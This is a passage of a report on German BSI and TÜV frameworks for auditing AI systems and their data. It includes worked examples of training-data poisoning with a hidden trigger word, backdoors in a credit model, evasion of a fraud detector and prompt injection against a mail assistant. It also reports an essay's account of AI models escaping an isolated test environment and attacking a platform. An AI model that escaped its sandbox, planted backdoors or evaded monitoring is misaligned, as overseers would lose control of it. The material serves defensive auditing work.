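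How large a gap is acceptable depends on its effect on the finished system. If applications from older and younger people look much the same, 500 may be plenty, but if older people often describe qualifications that no longer exist, even 2,000 may be too few.

The company can find out by testing the system on each group separately. An overall result could mislead it. If it sets aside a random part of its data for testing, only about 5% of the test applications will come from older people, as in the rest of its data. Suppose the system sorts 95% of younger applicants correctly but only 60% of older ones. Its accuracy would be about 93% in this test but 88% among the expected applicants, so it could pass a 90% threshold in testing and miss it in use.

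### Bias in the labels

Even balanced data can teach a model to discriminate. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applications come from people over 55, exactly the expected share, so the representativeness gap is zero. The labels record whom the employer invited to an interview. Among equally qualified people, it invited 30% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones. A model that learns from these labels will tend to prefer younger people.

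A metric that compares invitation rates would show the 20-point difference. But someone who knows the jobs has to judge whether the applicants were equally qualified.

The BSI published a white paper, "Bias in Artificial Intelligence", on 24 July 2025. Jonas Ditz and Elmar Lichtmeß wrote it in German as an introduction for developers, providers and operators. According to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, they use "bias" to mean unequal and consequently discriminatory treatment of users or companies.

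Under this definition, an imbalance in the training data can cause bias, but a provider has to check how the system treats people to find out whether it does. The definition is broader than AIC4's, which is limited to information security.

### Can quality metrics reveal poisoned data?

heise online reports that the BSI considers resistance to manipulation as important as correct and complete data. Metrics designed to find accidental errors can expose a careless poisoning attack, but a careful attacker can keep most of them unchanged.

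Suppose an attacker wants the recruitment system to favour certain people. The attacker gets 100 invented applications into the 10,000, all mentioning falconry as a hobby and all labelled "invite". The invented applicants have the same mix of ages and sexes as the real ones, so the metrics for representativeness barely change. No fields are empty, and if the attacker writes 100 different texts, a search for duplicates finds nothing either.

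Other checks have a better chance:

- **Checking labels again.** If the invented applicants are poorly qualified, reviewers who look at 1,000 random applications will find about ten that don't deserve the label. If they already expect 30 ordinary mistakes in such a sample, they may not notice the extra ten unless someone sees that all of them mention falconry. If the attacker invents well-qualified people, the labels look right.
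- **Comparing words with labels.** If the employer invited 30% of all applicants, a word that appears in 100 applications and always leads to an invitation stands out immediately.

The second check works less well for rare words. If 20,000 words appear in five applications each, about 49 will appear only in successful applications by chance (0.3⁵ × 20,000). An attacker who needs only five applications could hide a trigger word among these. A search of single words could also miss a trigger that combines two common words, and 20,000 words form almost 200 million pairs.

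If the company records which supplier delivered each application, it can respond to an attack by removing everything from a supplier it no longer trusts and training the model again. It can also store a checksum, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But if the file was poisoned before the checksum was created, the checksum will still match. Good results on every quality metric are therefore weak evidence that no one has deliberately tampered with the data, and the provider still needs to control who can add or change it.

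### Who chooses the metrics, and who can check them

According to Silicon Saxony, project managers and developers choose the measures that suit them and can then check systematically that the team has carried out those measures. Neither this announcement nor the heise report mentions pass marks, so providers probably have to set their own, as they do under AIC4.

QUAIDAL offers 143 metrics and methods, so a provider can report many good results and leave out the one that would reveal the main problem with its data.

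Starting with a defined claim, as recommended for robustness audits, also suits data assessment. The practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) judged data by whether it supported such a claim, rather than by a universal checklist. For the recruitment system, the claim could be "It sorts applicants over 55 as accurately as younger ones." The company would then need at least the number of different older applicants, a check of their labels and separate test results for each age group, all of which would be more urgent than counting empty postcode fields.

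QUAIDAL's modular design allows this approach, but the company would have to write down the claim before calculating anything. If it also recorded why it left out the obvious metrics, an auditor would have something specific to dispute.

The auditor would also need access to more than the results. Suppose the company reports a gap of one point for older applicants, after leaving out 3,000 applications without a date of birth. The figure may be correct for the other 7,000, but it doesn't show that the rest were left out. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests that regulators inspect the source code used to process the data, which would reveal the exclusion. It also concludes that fully checking the quality of training data often requires more access than current rules guarantee.

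### The very large text collections behind chatbots

The recruitment example works because the company knows who will apply. Developers of a general language model don't know all its future uses, so they can't say what a representative collection of texts would look like. They also rarely know the age or origin of the people who wrote the texts.

Size is another problem. At one minute per page, a reviewer would need 19,000 years of nonstop work to check a collection of ten billion web pages. Programs can search the whole collection for duplicates and count its languages and sources, but they can't reliably identify which pages are true. Reviewers could get a reasonable estimate of overall quality from a random sample of 1,000 pages, but as with poisoned photographs, the sample could easily miss pages planted by an attacker.

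The approach is much better suited to the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a model to a particular job. If a housing benefit office uses 5,000 old letters for this, it can compare their subjects and languages with the post it receives now and have experienced clerks check several hundred of the example answers. But it usually can't examine the texts on which the provider trained the model, so good results for the letters would cover only a small part of the model's training data.

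### Since the draft

BSI President Claudia Plattner invited comments on the draft, and readers could propose their own building blocks, measures and metrics. The agency does not appear to have published the comments or a revised edition.

No company appears to have published results based on QUAIDAL. Computer Weekly's *Warum KI an schlechter Datenqualität scheitert* mentions the catalogue as a sign that attention is moving from models to data. This is some evidence of interest in QUAIDAL, but it doesn't show that companies use it.

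ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics*, a technical report from May 2026, has a much shorter list than QUAIDAL's 143 metrics and methods. According to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, it defines 18 metrics and gives the formula for each. They cover basic quality (such as completeness and duplicates), usability, fairness and privacy. A small company may find the shorter list easier to start with, though it would still have to set its own limits.

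A planned European standard, prEN 18284, could matter more to providers than QUAIDAL. DIN, the German standards institute, says it covers training, validation and test data, with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. If the European Commission formally recognises the finished standard under the AI Act, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. QUAIDAL has no such legal effect. A provider preparing for December 2027 can already use QUAIDAL to look for gaps in its data, but should keep the raw counts as well as the results, because the standard may define the same metrics differently.

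## The test catalogues for finance and the federal administration

QUAIDAL covers only training data, but banks and ministries have to assess the whole system they use. In mid-2025 the BSI published two catalogues for this purpose, one for finance and one for the federal administration. BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), dated 2 June, is in English because it supports the AI Act and may interest banks and insurers across the EU. The administration catalogue covers generative AI and is in German. According to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), organisations in other sectors can use either one.

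### How a finance assessment starts

The finance catalogue came out of a BSI project called AICRIV-Finanz. It has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to the consultancy d-fine's web page *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. For each criterion, the catalogue lists the requirements to check, suitable test methods, possible tools, and references to standards and laws, including DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms.

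Not every criterion suits every system, so the assessment begins with a questionnaire. iason's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), another consultancy's summary, explains that the answers adapt the assessment to the system's characteristics and risk profile. Invented questions for two of a bank's systems show how this could work:

| Question | Credit model | Fraud detector | What the answer affects |
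|---|---|---|---|
| Does the result decide whether a customer gets something? | Yes, a loan | Only briefly, when it holds a payment | Fairness, explanations |
| Can outsiders try many inputs? | Hardly, since each application leaves a record | Yes, with every stolen card | Evasion tests |
| Did another company supply the model? | No | Yes | Supplier checks, contract |
| How often does the model change? | Once a year | Every week | Monitoring, release procedure |

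A wrong answer on the questionnaire can do more damage than a badly run test. If the bank forgets that its fraud detector contains a model bought from a supplier, the assessment may omit the supplier checks, and the final report could still show a "pass" for every remaining criterion. An assessor should therefore check the questionnaire against the actual system first, and the bank should fill it in again after every major change.

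A bank can use the catalogue for a self-assessment or have an outsider carry out the audit. In a self-assessment, the same team might answer the questionnaire, choose the tests and judge the results. This is useful for finding faults before an audit, but the results are weak evidence for anyone outside the bank.

### The ten areas

| Area | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|
| AI security and robustness | Evasion, backdoors, model theft, unusual inputs, AI-specific incidents |
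| IT security | Access controls, networks, supply chain |
| Monitoring | Performance in operation, anomalies, response to incidents |
| Performance | Correctness, efficiency, reliability, overfitting |
| Governance | Organisation, AI policies, staff skills, legal implications |
| Human oversight | Whether people can step in, and whether this works |
| Fairness | Bias, ethical questions, accessibility |
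| Transparency | Explanations, information for users, documentation |
| Data quality and management | Sources, integrity, consent, documentation |
| Development | Technical documentation, choice of model, controlled release |

The list comes from iason. The finance catalogue covers unequal treatment of customers as a subject in its own right, a clear change from AIC4, which covers bias only where it affects security. The AI Act probably explains the difference, since a catalogue meant to support it could hardly leave out discrimination.

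Advisori's *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector* (2025), a consultancy's blog post, gives the numbers and subjects of some criteria:

- AISR-17 and AISR-18 cover model theft and manipulated outputs. A thief who has copied the fraud detector can find out at home which payments it lets through.
- GOV-12 requires documented responsibilities for the whole life cycle. Without them, a bank may lose hours deciding who can switch off a faulty model.
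- DQM-09 requires the bank to implement people's data rights technically, including the right to erasure. Otherwise a model might still reveal something about a customer whose records the bank has deleted.

An auditor can't check DQM-09 by searching the database alone. The search can confirm that the customer's record is gone, but the model's weights still reflect that record until the bank retrains the model without it. The auditor would also need the deletion date, the date of the next training run and the list of records used in it.

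TR-01, on explanations, has a different problem. An auditor can confirm that a bank produces figures to explain a refusal, but cannot easily confirm that they reflect the real reasons. Baker Tilly's *ICT risks when using AI* describes how a lender can calculate what each fact contributed to a score, so that income might raise it by 0.2 and credit history lower it by 0.4. Five months before the finance catalogue came out, the BSI had questioned whether such methods are reliable enough for assessments.

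### A fraud detector, from requirement to verdict

The BSI pairs document checks with technical tests. An invented example for evasion shows why an assessor needs both.

A bank processes a million card payments a month, of which 1,000 are known to be fraudulent. Its model stops 800 of the fraudulent payments. The requirement could be "The bank tests whether fraudsters can avoid detection by changing their payments, and keeps the remaining risk below a level it has justified."

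The assessor first asks for the risk analysis, the test plan, the model version and the reasons for the chosen level. The bank has decided that the model must still stop at least 60% of fraudulent payments under attack, because the bank's reserves can cover the losses at that rate. The test plan covers changes to the amount and time of a payment but omits changes to the shop, which a thief with a stolen card can also choose.

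The testers add the shop to the plan and take 400 fraudulent payments that the model had stopped. They may change anything the thief controls, but not the cardholder's history. They get 20 attempts per payment and must keep at least 70% of the original amount, because a thief gains little from a payment of two euros. In 140 of the 400 cases, they find a version that the model accepts. The share of fraud it stops therefore falls from 80% to 52% (0.8 × 260 / 400), and the bank fails the test.

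The bank could retrain the model, but it chooses the simpler remedy of blocking a card after three refused payments. The testers, now limited to three attempts per case, succeed in 60 of 400 new cases. The model now stops 68% under attack, and the bank passes. The rule also blocks some honest customers, and the bank should count them before calling the remedy a success.

This verdict depends on how much of the fraud the bank knows about. Suppose another 250 fraudulent payments a month go unnoticed because the cardholders never check their statements. The model has missed all of them, so it stops 800 of 1,250 in normal operation, or 64%. Under attack it stops only about 54%, which is below the bank's limit. The assessor could ask for a sample of accepted payments and have staff call the cardholders, but with 250 cases in a million payments, they would have to make about 4,000 calls to expect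 to find one.

### Searching a credit model for a trigger

Advisori's *AI in finance* (2025) describes a possible backdoor in a credit model. An attacker adds manipulated records to the training data so that the model learns to approve applications with a particular combination of postcodes, and the bank does not notice until the loans default.

A tester has a better chance of finding a backdoor trigger in an application form than one like a sticker on a road sign, because a form has a limited number of fields. Germany has about 8,200 postcode areas, so if the trigger is a pair of postcodes, such as those for home and employer, there are about 67 million possible pairs. A computer that scores 10,000 applications per second can try every pair in a rejected application in less than two hours and check whether any of them leads to an approval.

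The search soon becomes impractical as the trigger gets more complicated. If the trigger also includes the loan amount in whole euros, up to 50,000, the search takes more than ten years. The search also requires a copy of the model. If the bank rents the model at one cent per query, even the search for postcode pairs costs about €670,000.

### What the project set out to test

In the call for tenders *Projekt 587 TP 1* (2023), the BSI sought a contractor to write criteria and test methods and then examine them in suitable use cases. The contractor also had to look for tools that can check AI algorithms in finance, record the state of the art and identify open problems. Bidders needed recent experience with complex financial technology, AI in finance and attacks on AI systems.

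According to d-fine, the accompanying study describes how the project developed and validated the catalogue with real use cases from the financial sector. It also shows how to apply individual criteria with suitable methods and tools, from development and validation to operation and later changes.

That is more practical testing than the Certification Readiness Matrix had when it appeared. But "validated" could mean either that testers can carry out the checks or that the checks find real faults. A project could test whether the checks find faults by hiding known ones in ten models and giving the models to assessors who don't know which faults to look for. d-fine's account mentions no error rates from such a test and none of the open problems that the BSI had asked for.

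The BSI accepted bids for the project until 14 November 2023 and planned 22 months for the work, so the planned end was September 2025 at the earliest. It published the catalogue three months before that. The BSI also advertised a parallel project in *Projekt 587 Teilprojekt 2* (2023), which applied the same approach to agriculture.

### The catalogue for the federal administration

The federal administration catalogue is for generative AI. It covers a chatbot that drafts letters, but not a conventional program that looks for suspicious tax returns. A tax authority would probably find more useful criteria for that program in the finance catalogue.

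usd describes the administration catalogue as a non-binding guide that takes a risk-based approach. It covers the whole life of a system, from development through operation to decommissioning, with guidelines for risk analysis, documentation and regular reviews. Suppose a federal office that pays child benefit uses the same kind of mail assistant as the city's housing benefit office. Each of these subjects then answers a different risk:

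| Subject | What could otherwise go wrong | What the office can show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Nobody considers instructions hidden in emails | An entry for every relevant risk on the list by Alt and colleagues |
| Documentation | Nobody can tell which model version drafted a wrong letter | A log with the version and the clerk's changes |
| Regular review | The supplier replaces the model after the test | Dates and results of repeated tests |
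| Decommissioning | The old assistant's account can still open files | Proof that the account and the searchable archive are gone |

The last row, on shutting a system down, is easy to forget. BMDS's *KI-Guide* (2025), the federal digital ministry's guide for authorities that introduce AI, divides the life cycle into five phases, the last of which is maintenance and further development. The November 2025 version also concentrates on planning and describes its treatment of the later phases as incomplete. An office that relies only on this guide could plan an assistant well but still lack a procedure for shutting it down.

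#### Who has to follow it

Authorities don't have to follow a non-binding catalogue, even if some of its criteria contain the word "must". The federal government's general AI guidelines don't change this. *AI guidelines* from heise online reports that the interior ministry wrote them as recommendations for staff and authorities. Under BMDS's *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, each authority decides which AI systems it allows.

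An authority can bind itself to a criterion through an internal instruction and bind a supplier through a contract. Contracts matter more for generative AI, because hardly any authority trains its own large model. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a report on answers to parliament from October 2026, mentions a government framework contract worth up to €250 million for secure AI platform services. A clause in that contract requiring suppliers to announce model changes would apply to every service ordered under it, so individual offices would not have to negotiate the requirement themselves.

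### Checking a model that someone else built

An authority can use an outside model by sending requests to a provider's cloud, or by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers. In a study of federal projects, the Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a research centre on public-sector IT, found that most use downloaded models. The projects rely mainly on open models from outside Europe, which they can replace with little or moderate effort.

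The two methods allow different checks:

| Question | Rented in the cloud | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it make mistakes in our letters? | Test it | Test it |
| What may the assistant open or send? | Check the office's own settings | Check the office's own settings |
| Is it still the version we tested? | Ask the provider and repeat the tests | Compare the file's checksum |
| Can the supplier read our emails? | Rely on the contract and audit reports | Block and monitor the connection to the internet |
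| Did someone poison the training data? | Can't tell | Can't reliably tell |

Most of the useful checks don't require access to the model's weights. The office can measure errors on its own letters, test whether the assistant follows instructions hidden in emails, and limit the assistant's permissions. But none of these checks lets the office inspect the training data, and a matching checksum doesn't rule out a backdoor in the published file.

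Two hundred test requests a month may be too few to detect an unannounced change in a rented model. Suppose the office repeats the same 200 requests every month, and this month 20 answers have got worse and 12 have got better. Even if the model had not changed, random variation in its wording would produce a difference at least this large about once in five months. With 2,000 requests and the same proportions (200 worse, 120 better), the office could practically rule out chance.

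#### Tests and information from others

Authorities can share some of this work. Bundesdruckerei's *MÖVE-Benchmark geht online* announces a comparison of more than 50 language models for public bodies. The state-owned security printer built nine German test datasets from legal texts, administrative documents and ministry publications. The benchmark measures, among other things, how well the models summarise texts and answer questions, and how often they invent facts. Bundesdruckerei is developing further tests for cybersecurity, robustness and factual accuracy with the BSI.

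Such a comparison helps an office choose a model, but the result applies only to the model itself. The office's assistant also includes a document search, written instructions and access rights. A model that rarely invents facts can still quote an outdated rule if the search retrieves an old circular.

The office needs information from the supplier about the model's origin. On 12 May 2026, the G7 cybersecurity agencies and the European Commission published minimum contents for a software bill of materials for AI, in work led by the BSI and its Italian counterpart, ACN. Dr. Web's *Stückliste für KI* (2026) notes that using the list is voluntary for now. IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* says it should include the model's version and checksums, the origin and known biases of the training data, and protective measures against prompt injection, among other things. The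 agencies stress that such a list can't secure the supply chain by itself. If a supplier writes "training data checked for manipulation", the office can hold the supplier to that statement but can't repeat the check.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to anyone who builds a system with their model. The Act exempts free and open-source models from this unless they pose a "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. Providers of exempt models must still publish a summary of the training content. Federal projects that run open models therefore often have the weakest legal claim to documentation despite having the best technical access.

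The BSI doesn't examine every important model itself. mobiFlip reports that the agency is in contact with the US company Anthropic about its model Mythos but had not tested it by October 2026. That month, BSI President Claudia Plattner called for rules that go beyond voluntary commitments and for a body to check whether companies comply with them (Presse Augsburg, *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*).

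### How specific the two catalogues are

The finance catalogue gives assessors more guidance than the administration catalogue. Each criterion comes with methods, tools and legal references, and iason reports that the BSI has linked every criterion to articles of the AI Act, particularly those on risk management, transparency, robustness and quality management. usd's account of the administration catalogue mentions guidelines for analysis, documentation and review, but no links to the Act.

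A criterion may link to an article of the Act that doesn't apply to the system being tested. The Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk but expressly exempts those that detect financial fraud. The invented bank would therefore apply the same evasion criterion to its credit-scoring system to prepare for a legal duty, and to its fraud detection system as good practice. GOV-02, which requires a quality management system for AI, is another example. A financial firm that is the provider of a high-risk system can meet most of the Act's corresponding duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it.

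In a public authority, the classification depends on what the assistant does. A system that assesses whether someone is entitled to an essential public benefit is high-risk, while one that only drafts replies probably isn't. If the authority later let the drafting system recommend "approve" or "reject", it would have to reassess the classification.

Nicole Trebel, a consultant at usd, criticises both catalogues for not defining specific methods, thresholds or test procedures. According to the BSI, the finance catalogue does suggest methods and tools, but it doesn't prescribe them. Two banks could therefore follow its suggestions and still test the same fraud detector differently, one with three attempts per payment and the other with 20. Trebel also points out that companies need considerable expertise to apply the criteria, and that the BSI calls meeting them only a "possible contribution"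 to compliance with the AI Act.

Her colleague Raphael Heinlein considers the criteria detailed enough for internal and external audits, and said in August 2025 that such audits were already under way in the financial sector. usd sells these audits and does not name any bank, so his statement shows some demand but not how well the criteria work.

### What banks have received since

The BSI does not appear to have revised either catalogue, but banks now have other documents to consider. In September 2025 DIN published *Fairness of AI-based applications in the financial sector*, a free 35-page specification. Fairness is also one of the ten areas in the finance catalogue.

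The financial supervisor BaFin followed on 18 December with its *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025). The guidance deals with AI mainly through DORA and has a chapter on testing. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, it is non-binding, but closer supervision can be expected. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* reports that BaFin points to simulated poisoning and evasion attacks as well as penetration tests, and that one commentator takes the guidance to mean that approving a system once, at launch, is not enough.

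A bank will probably prioritize this guidance because banks are supervised by BaFin, not the BSI. It could use the evasion test for the fraud detector for both documents, as long as it repeats the test when the model changes. BaFin needs the BSI's agreement for its AI Act test specifications, so criteria from the voluntary catalogue could still be used in official inspections.

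## A5: the 2026 draft framework for auditing AI systems

In July 2026 the BSI published a draft of the *AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture*, called A5 for its five As. The draft has a much wider reach than the BSI's 2025 catalogues, which are for particular sectors, and AIC4, which is for cloud services. finanzen.at's *Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Systemen* (2026), a short notice of a heise online report, announced this first "Community Draft" on 7 July. The draft came out only in German, and the BSI accepted comments until 31 August.

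A5 is meant to become a standard framework for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The BSI's AIC4 has offered criteria and an audit method for this purpose since 2021, so usd goes too far in saying that the BSI is now providing them for the first time. A5 is new in that it is for everyone along the AI value chain, including organisations that only use a system someone else built, and that its first criteria don't depend on any particular technology or application.

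usd's account describes the structure and the audit method, but lists no subject areas and quotes no criteria.

### What a baseline module can require

The draft's criteria make up a baseline module. The name suggests that modules for particular technologies or uses will follow, though usd doesn't name any. Further modules would fit the modular catalogue the BSI presented in Brussels in 2023.

A criterion that has to fit every AI system can't mention pixels or emails. Suppose it says: "Before each release, the organisation tests the system against the AI-specific attacks in its risk analysis, and releases it only if the remaining risk is acceptable." This wording is invented, as are the details of the two systems it is applied to here:

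| | Map service that reads speed limits | Mail assistant in a housing benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A sticker on a road sign | An instruction hidden in an email |
| Test | A program searches for sticker positions that cause errors on 1,000 photographs | Testers write 300 manipulated emails |
| Evidence | Attack settings, photographs, model version, results | The emails, the assistant's actions, its permissions, model version |
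| Left to the organisation | Sticker size, length of the search, pass mark | The testers' skill, attempts per email, which actions count as a failure |

The same sentence works for both systems only because it leaves out everything in the last row. A module for language models could fill in the right-hand column, for instance by setting a minimum number of attempts. Until such a module exists, an auditor using the baseline has to rely on the organisation's own choices, much as under AIC4.

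The audit method follows C5 and the assurance standard ISAE 3000, which requires criteria to be reliable, among other conditions. This means that different auditors who examine the same system in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent results. The word "acceptable" in the invented criterion would be a problem because one auditor might accept three successful attacks in 300 and another might accept none. The organisation can solve this by writing down its limit before the test, so that both auditors judge the result against the same number, though they could still disagree about whether that number is sensible.

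#### A criterion on traceability

Some properties are easier to state in general terms. For example, another invented criterion could read, "The operator can determine afterwards which version of the system and which inputs led to a result."

For the mail assistant, the auditor picks 25 letters from the past twelve months. For each one, the office has to produce the original email, the files the assistant opened, the model version and the clerk's changes. This is ordinary audit work that requires no knowledge of neural networks. If one letter in ten can't be traced, there is still a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) that the sample includes none of those letters and the auditor misses the problem.

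The criterion also does not specify how long the office must keep its logs. The AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. If the office also keeps its logs for six months and the auditor comes once a year, the auditor will be unable to trace half of the year's letters. The office could keep the logs longer, subject to data protection law, or the auditor could come twice a year.

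### Several organisations, one system

AIC4 covers one cloud provider and its service. A5 is also for the people who develop, operate or oversee a system, and they often work for different organisations. A US company might train the language model behind the mail assistant, a German software firm might build the assistant around it, and a cloud company might run it for the office.

In C5 audits, a provider can include a subcontractor's controls in its own report, so the auditor tests them too, or leave them out and refer to the subcontractor's report. The second option is cheaper and may be the only one available to a small software firm, which can hardly send its auditor to a large model developer.

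It can also leave gaps. For example, the software firm might test the assistant against prompt injection with the send function switched off and state this in its report, while the cloud company reports that the servers are secure. If the office then switches the send function on, both reports are still correct, but nobody has tested the assistant as the office uses it.

C5 reports partly deal with this by listing what customers must do themselves. An A5 report on the assistant would need a similar list, with entries such as "The operator does not allow the assistant to send emails without review." Because A5 is also for operators, an auditor could then check whether the office follows the list, which an audit of the supplier alone can't show.

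### A5 and the BSI's other catalogues

The BSI does not appear to have said that A5 replaces AIC4. A5 is currently a draft, while AIC4 is a finished catalogue that the BSI has decided not to update. A5 could still take over AIC4's role in practice, because it uses the same kind of audit and isn't limited to cloud services.

Another reason to expect this is that auditors can use the C5 edition on which AIC4 builds only until mid-2027. If the final A5 comes out before then, some providers will probably switch to it. Their old evidence may not carry over, because AIC4 requires specific things, such as an attack on the training process, that a baseline for all technologies may leave out.

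Computer Weekly's *BSI C3A* describes another recent BSI catalogue, which sets criteria for how independent a cloud service is from foreign companies and legal systems. C3A leaves out security because C5 covers it, and requires the provider to meet C5 as well. A5 can't simply do the same, because an authority that runs a downloaded model on its own computers isn't a cloud provider, and C5 would be a poor fit for its systems. The authority still needs access controls and backups, so A5 has to cover these itself or refer to another baseline for ordinary IT.

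### A5 and the European standards

usd expects the draft to interest organisations that are implementing the AI Act. An A5 report would not settle whether a system complies with it.

The Act has its own procedure for that, the conformity assessment. DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework* is a project for a standard that describes the steps for both routes in Article 43 of the Act. The provider either checks its own system or has a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by the state, examine its quality management system and technical documentation. On both routes, the provider then declares that the system conforms to the Act, a declaration that an ISAE 3000 report does not contain.

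Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems might need assessment by a notified body. Providers of recruitment or credit scoring software follow the first route, which doesn't involve one. An A5 audit could therefore be the only time an outsider examines a recruitment system before customers use it. This seems to be A5's best use under the Act, even though A5 has no legal effect there.

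A provider that wants a legal benefit has to follow the harmonised European standards, which are late. DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German and English edition of the planned risk management standard, was published as a draft on 11 September. A company that started preparing in autumn 2026 therefore had a draft German framework and draft European standards, with no guarantee that they would be consistent.

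ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026) is also unfinished, and was open for public comment until 3 November. It is meant for people who design such schemes, so it could be useful to the BSI if the agency ever wanted to turn A5 into a certification.

A5 could also have an indirect effect if the BSI reuses A5's criteria in the test specifications it must write with the Bundesnetzagentur. In its March statement on the German implementing law, the BSI (2026) supported treating cybersecurity as the foundation of trustworthy AI, so it would most likely reuse the security criteria.

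### After the consultation

The BSI does not appear to have published the comments or a final version by December 2026. usd had announced that it would take part in the open consultation, which it called an important step towards a practical standard. usd also has a commercial interest in the result, since its page about AI audits already lists A5 among the frameworks it can use.

An audit against a draft can help an organisation find gaps. The audit report should name the draft version, because criteria can change or get new numbers in the final text, as the BSI's generative AI risks did.

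### Can last year's audit vouch for today's system?

Many AI systems change faster than auditors can report on them. For example, a provider might release a new version every week. If its Type 2 report covering 2026 reaches customers in March 2027, it remains the latest until March 2028. By then, the provider has released about 60 versions that the report doesn't cover.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that document-based audits done at a single point in time can't keep up with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because their behaviour varies from run to run and organisations deploy them in many places. They propose continuous assurance instead.

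A Type 2 report partly answers the objection, because it covers a period in which the system kept changing. If the report shows that the provider tested each of its 52 versions in 2026 and held back the three that failed, a customer has some reason to expect it to test version 53 too, since an organisation usually changes more slowly than its model. The customer still learns little from the report about how version 53 behaves.

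That argument holds only if the organisation stays the same in the ways that matter. If a provider replaces its test team or switches to a different base model, customers can no longer rely on last year's report to assess this year's product. They could ask for a contract that requires notice of such changes. Some providers send a letter from management stating that nothing important has changed since the last report, but no auditor has checked that claim.

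#### What monitoring adds

The AI Act also imposes duties after the audit. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents. They will need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

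To see how much monitoring can catch, suppose the housing benefit office lets its assistant send 10,000 routine replies a week without review, and clerks check a random 250 of them afterwards. Normally 2% of replies contain a mistake, so the clerks find about five. The office investigates whenever they find eleven or more. With an unchanged model, that happens by chance about once in 18 months. If a new version raises the error rate to 6%, there is an 89% chance that the first week's check will lead the office to investigate.

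An annual audit could not react that quickly, but an auditor can make the monitoring more credible by checking whether the clerks drew a random sample and what the office did when the alarm went off.

The same check is nearly useless against a single attack. If one manipulated email makes the assistant send out another applicant's file, the clerks have a 2.5% chance of seeing that reply, and only after the file has been sent. Limiting the assistant's permissions protects against such an attack far better than an audit report or a sample.

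The CABCA specification, as described by Fraunhofer FOKUS, already sets out a more automated version. It defines how to choose what an audit covers, turn legal requirements into measurements and repeat the assessment continuously. Companies can use it for self-assessment or external audits. It would work very well for the error rate in the example, but someone still has to decide what to measure, and the measurements won't reveal an attack that nobody thought of.

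Many companies aren't ready for such an audit. The press release *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet* reports on a 2026 survey by the TÜV-Verband and the BSI of more than 500 companies with at least 20 employees. Among those that use AI, 52% test applications for security and other criteria before use, but only 40% log or monitor how AI is used, so an auditor checking a year of monitoring would find no records at most of them. Of the companies that use AI or plan to use it, only 11% have special procedures for AI security incidents.

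#### Systems that act on their own

The objection is stronger for AI agents. Aleksandra Sowa's essay *Trial, Error, Trust* (Das Informatik-Magazin, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, new OpenAI models apparently found unknown vulnerabilities in an isolated test environment, got onto the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She points out that the models did what they were built to do, and sees the incident as a sign that AI needs dependable tests.

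An auditor checking the control "We test agents only in an isolated environment" would find no deviation if no agent had escaped in a year. But a year without an escape only rules out a rate above about three a year (at 95% confidence). Even that limit holds for next year only if next year's agents are no better at escaping than last year's, which is a bad assumption when more capable models come out every few months.

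The reply based on Type 2 reports is therefore much weaker for agents than for the map service. A procedure can run for years without failing because nothing has seriously tested it. A better criterion would require the organisation to attack its own barriers with the newest model before giving that model more freedom, and to stop if the barriers fail. The auditor could check the dates, the results and who had the authority to stop. Whether the final text of A5 includes such a criterion is one of the more important things to check.

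### The TÜV certificates

The German TÜV organisations are working on an AI certificate, something the BSI has so far avoided in its catalogues. According to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, their joint programme starts regular operation in 2027. In September 2026, *Soll Vertrauen stärken*, a dpa news agency report in the Rhein-Zeitung, had still described a gradual introduction from the end of that year as possible.

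Companies can choose among three certifications, *AI Core Check*, *AI Risk Coverage* and *AI Assurance*, depending on the use and its risks. *AI Core Check* covers central quality and safety requirements for systems that aren't high-risk. For *AI Risk Coverage*, the examiners assess the risks in a particular use, then check documents and visit the provider to see how it limits those risks. The TÜV AI.Lab, which the organisations founded in 2023, developed the criteria with their specialists. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege.

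| | A5 | TÜV programme |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the criteria | BSI | TÜV AI.Lab and the TÜV organisations |
| Result | A report with an auditor's opinion | A certificate |
| Who decides whether the result is good enough | The reader, for the intended use | The certifier, for the use it examined |
| Status in December 2026 | Draft | Pilot completed, regular operation from 2027 |

The housing benefit office would probably find a certificate easier to use, because it may have no one who can judge an attack test. A car manufacturer with its own laboratory would learn more from a detailed report. Buyers need to know for which use a system was tested and which risks the test covered, according to Joachim Bühler, managing director of the TÜV-Verband, quoted by ap Verlag. A certificate without this information would be no better than a report containing only "no deviations".

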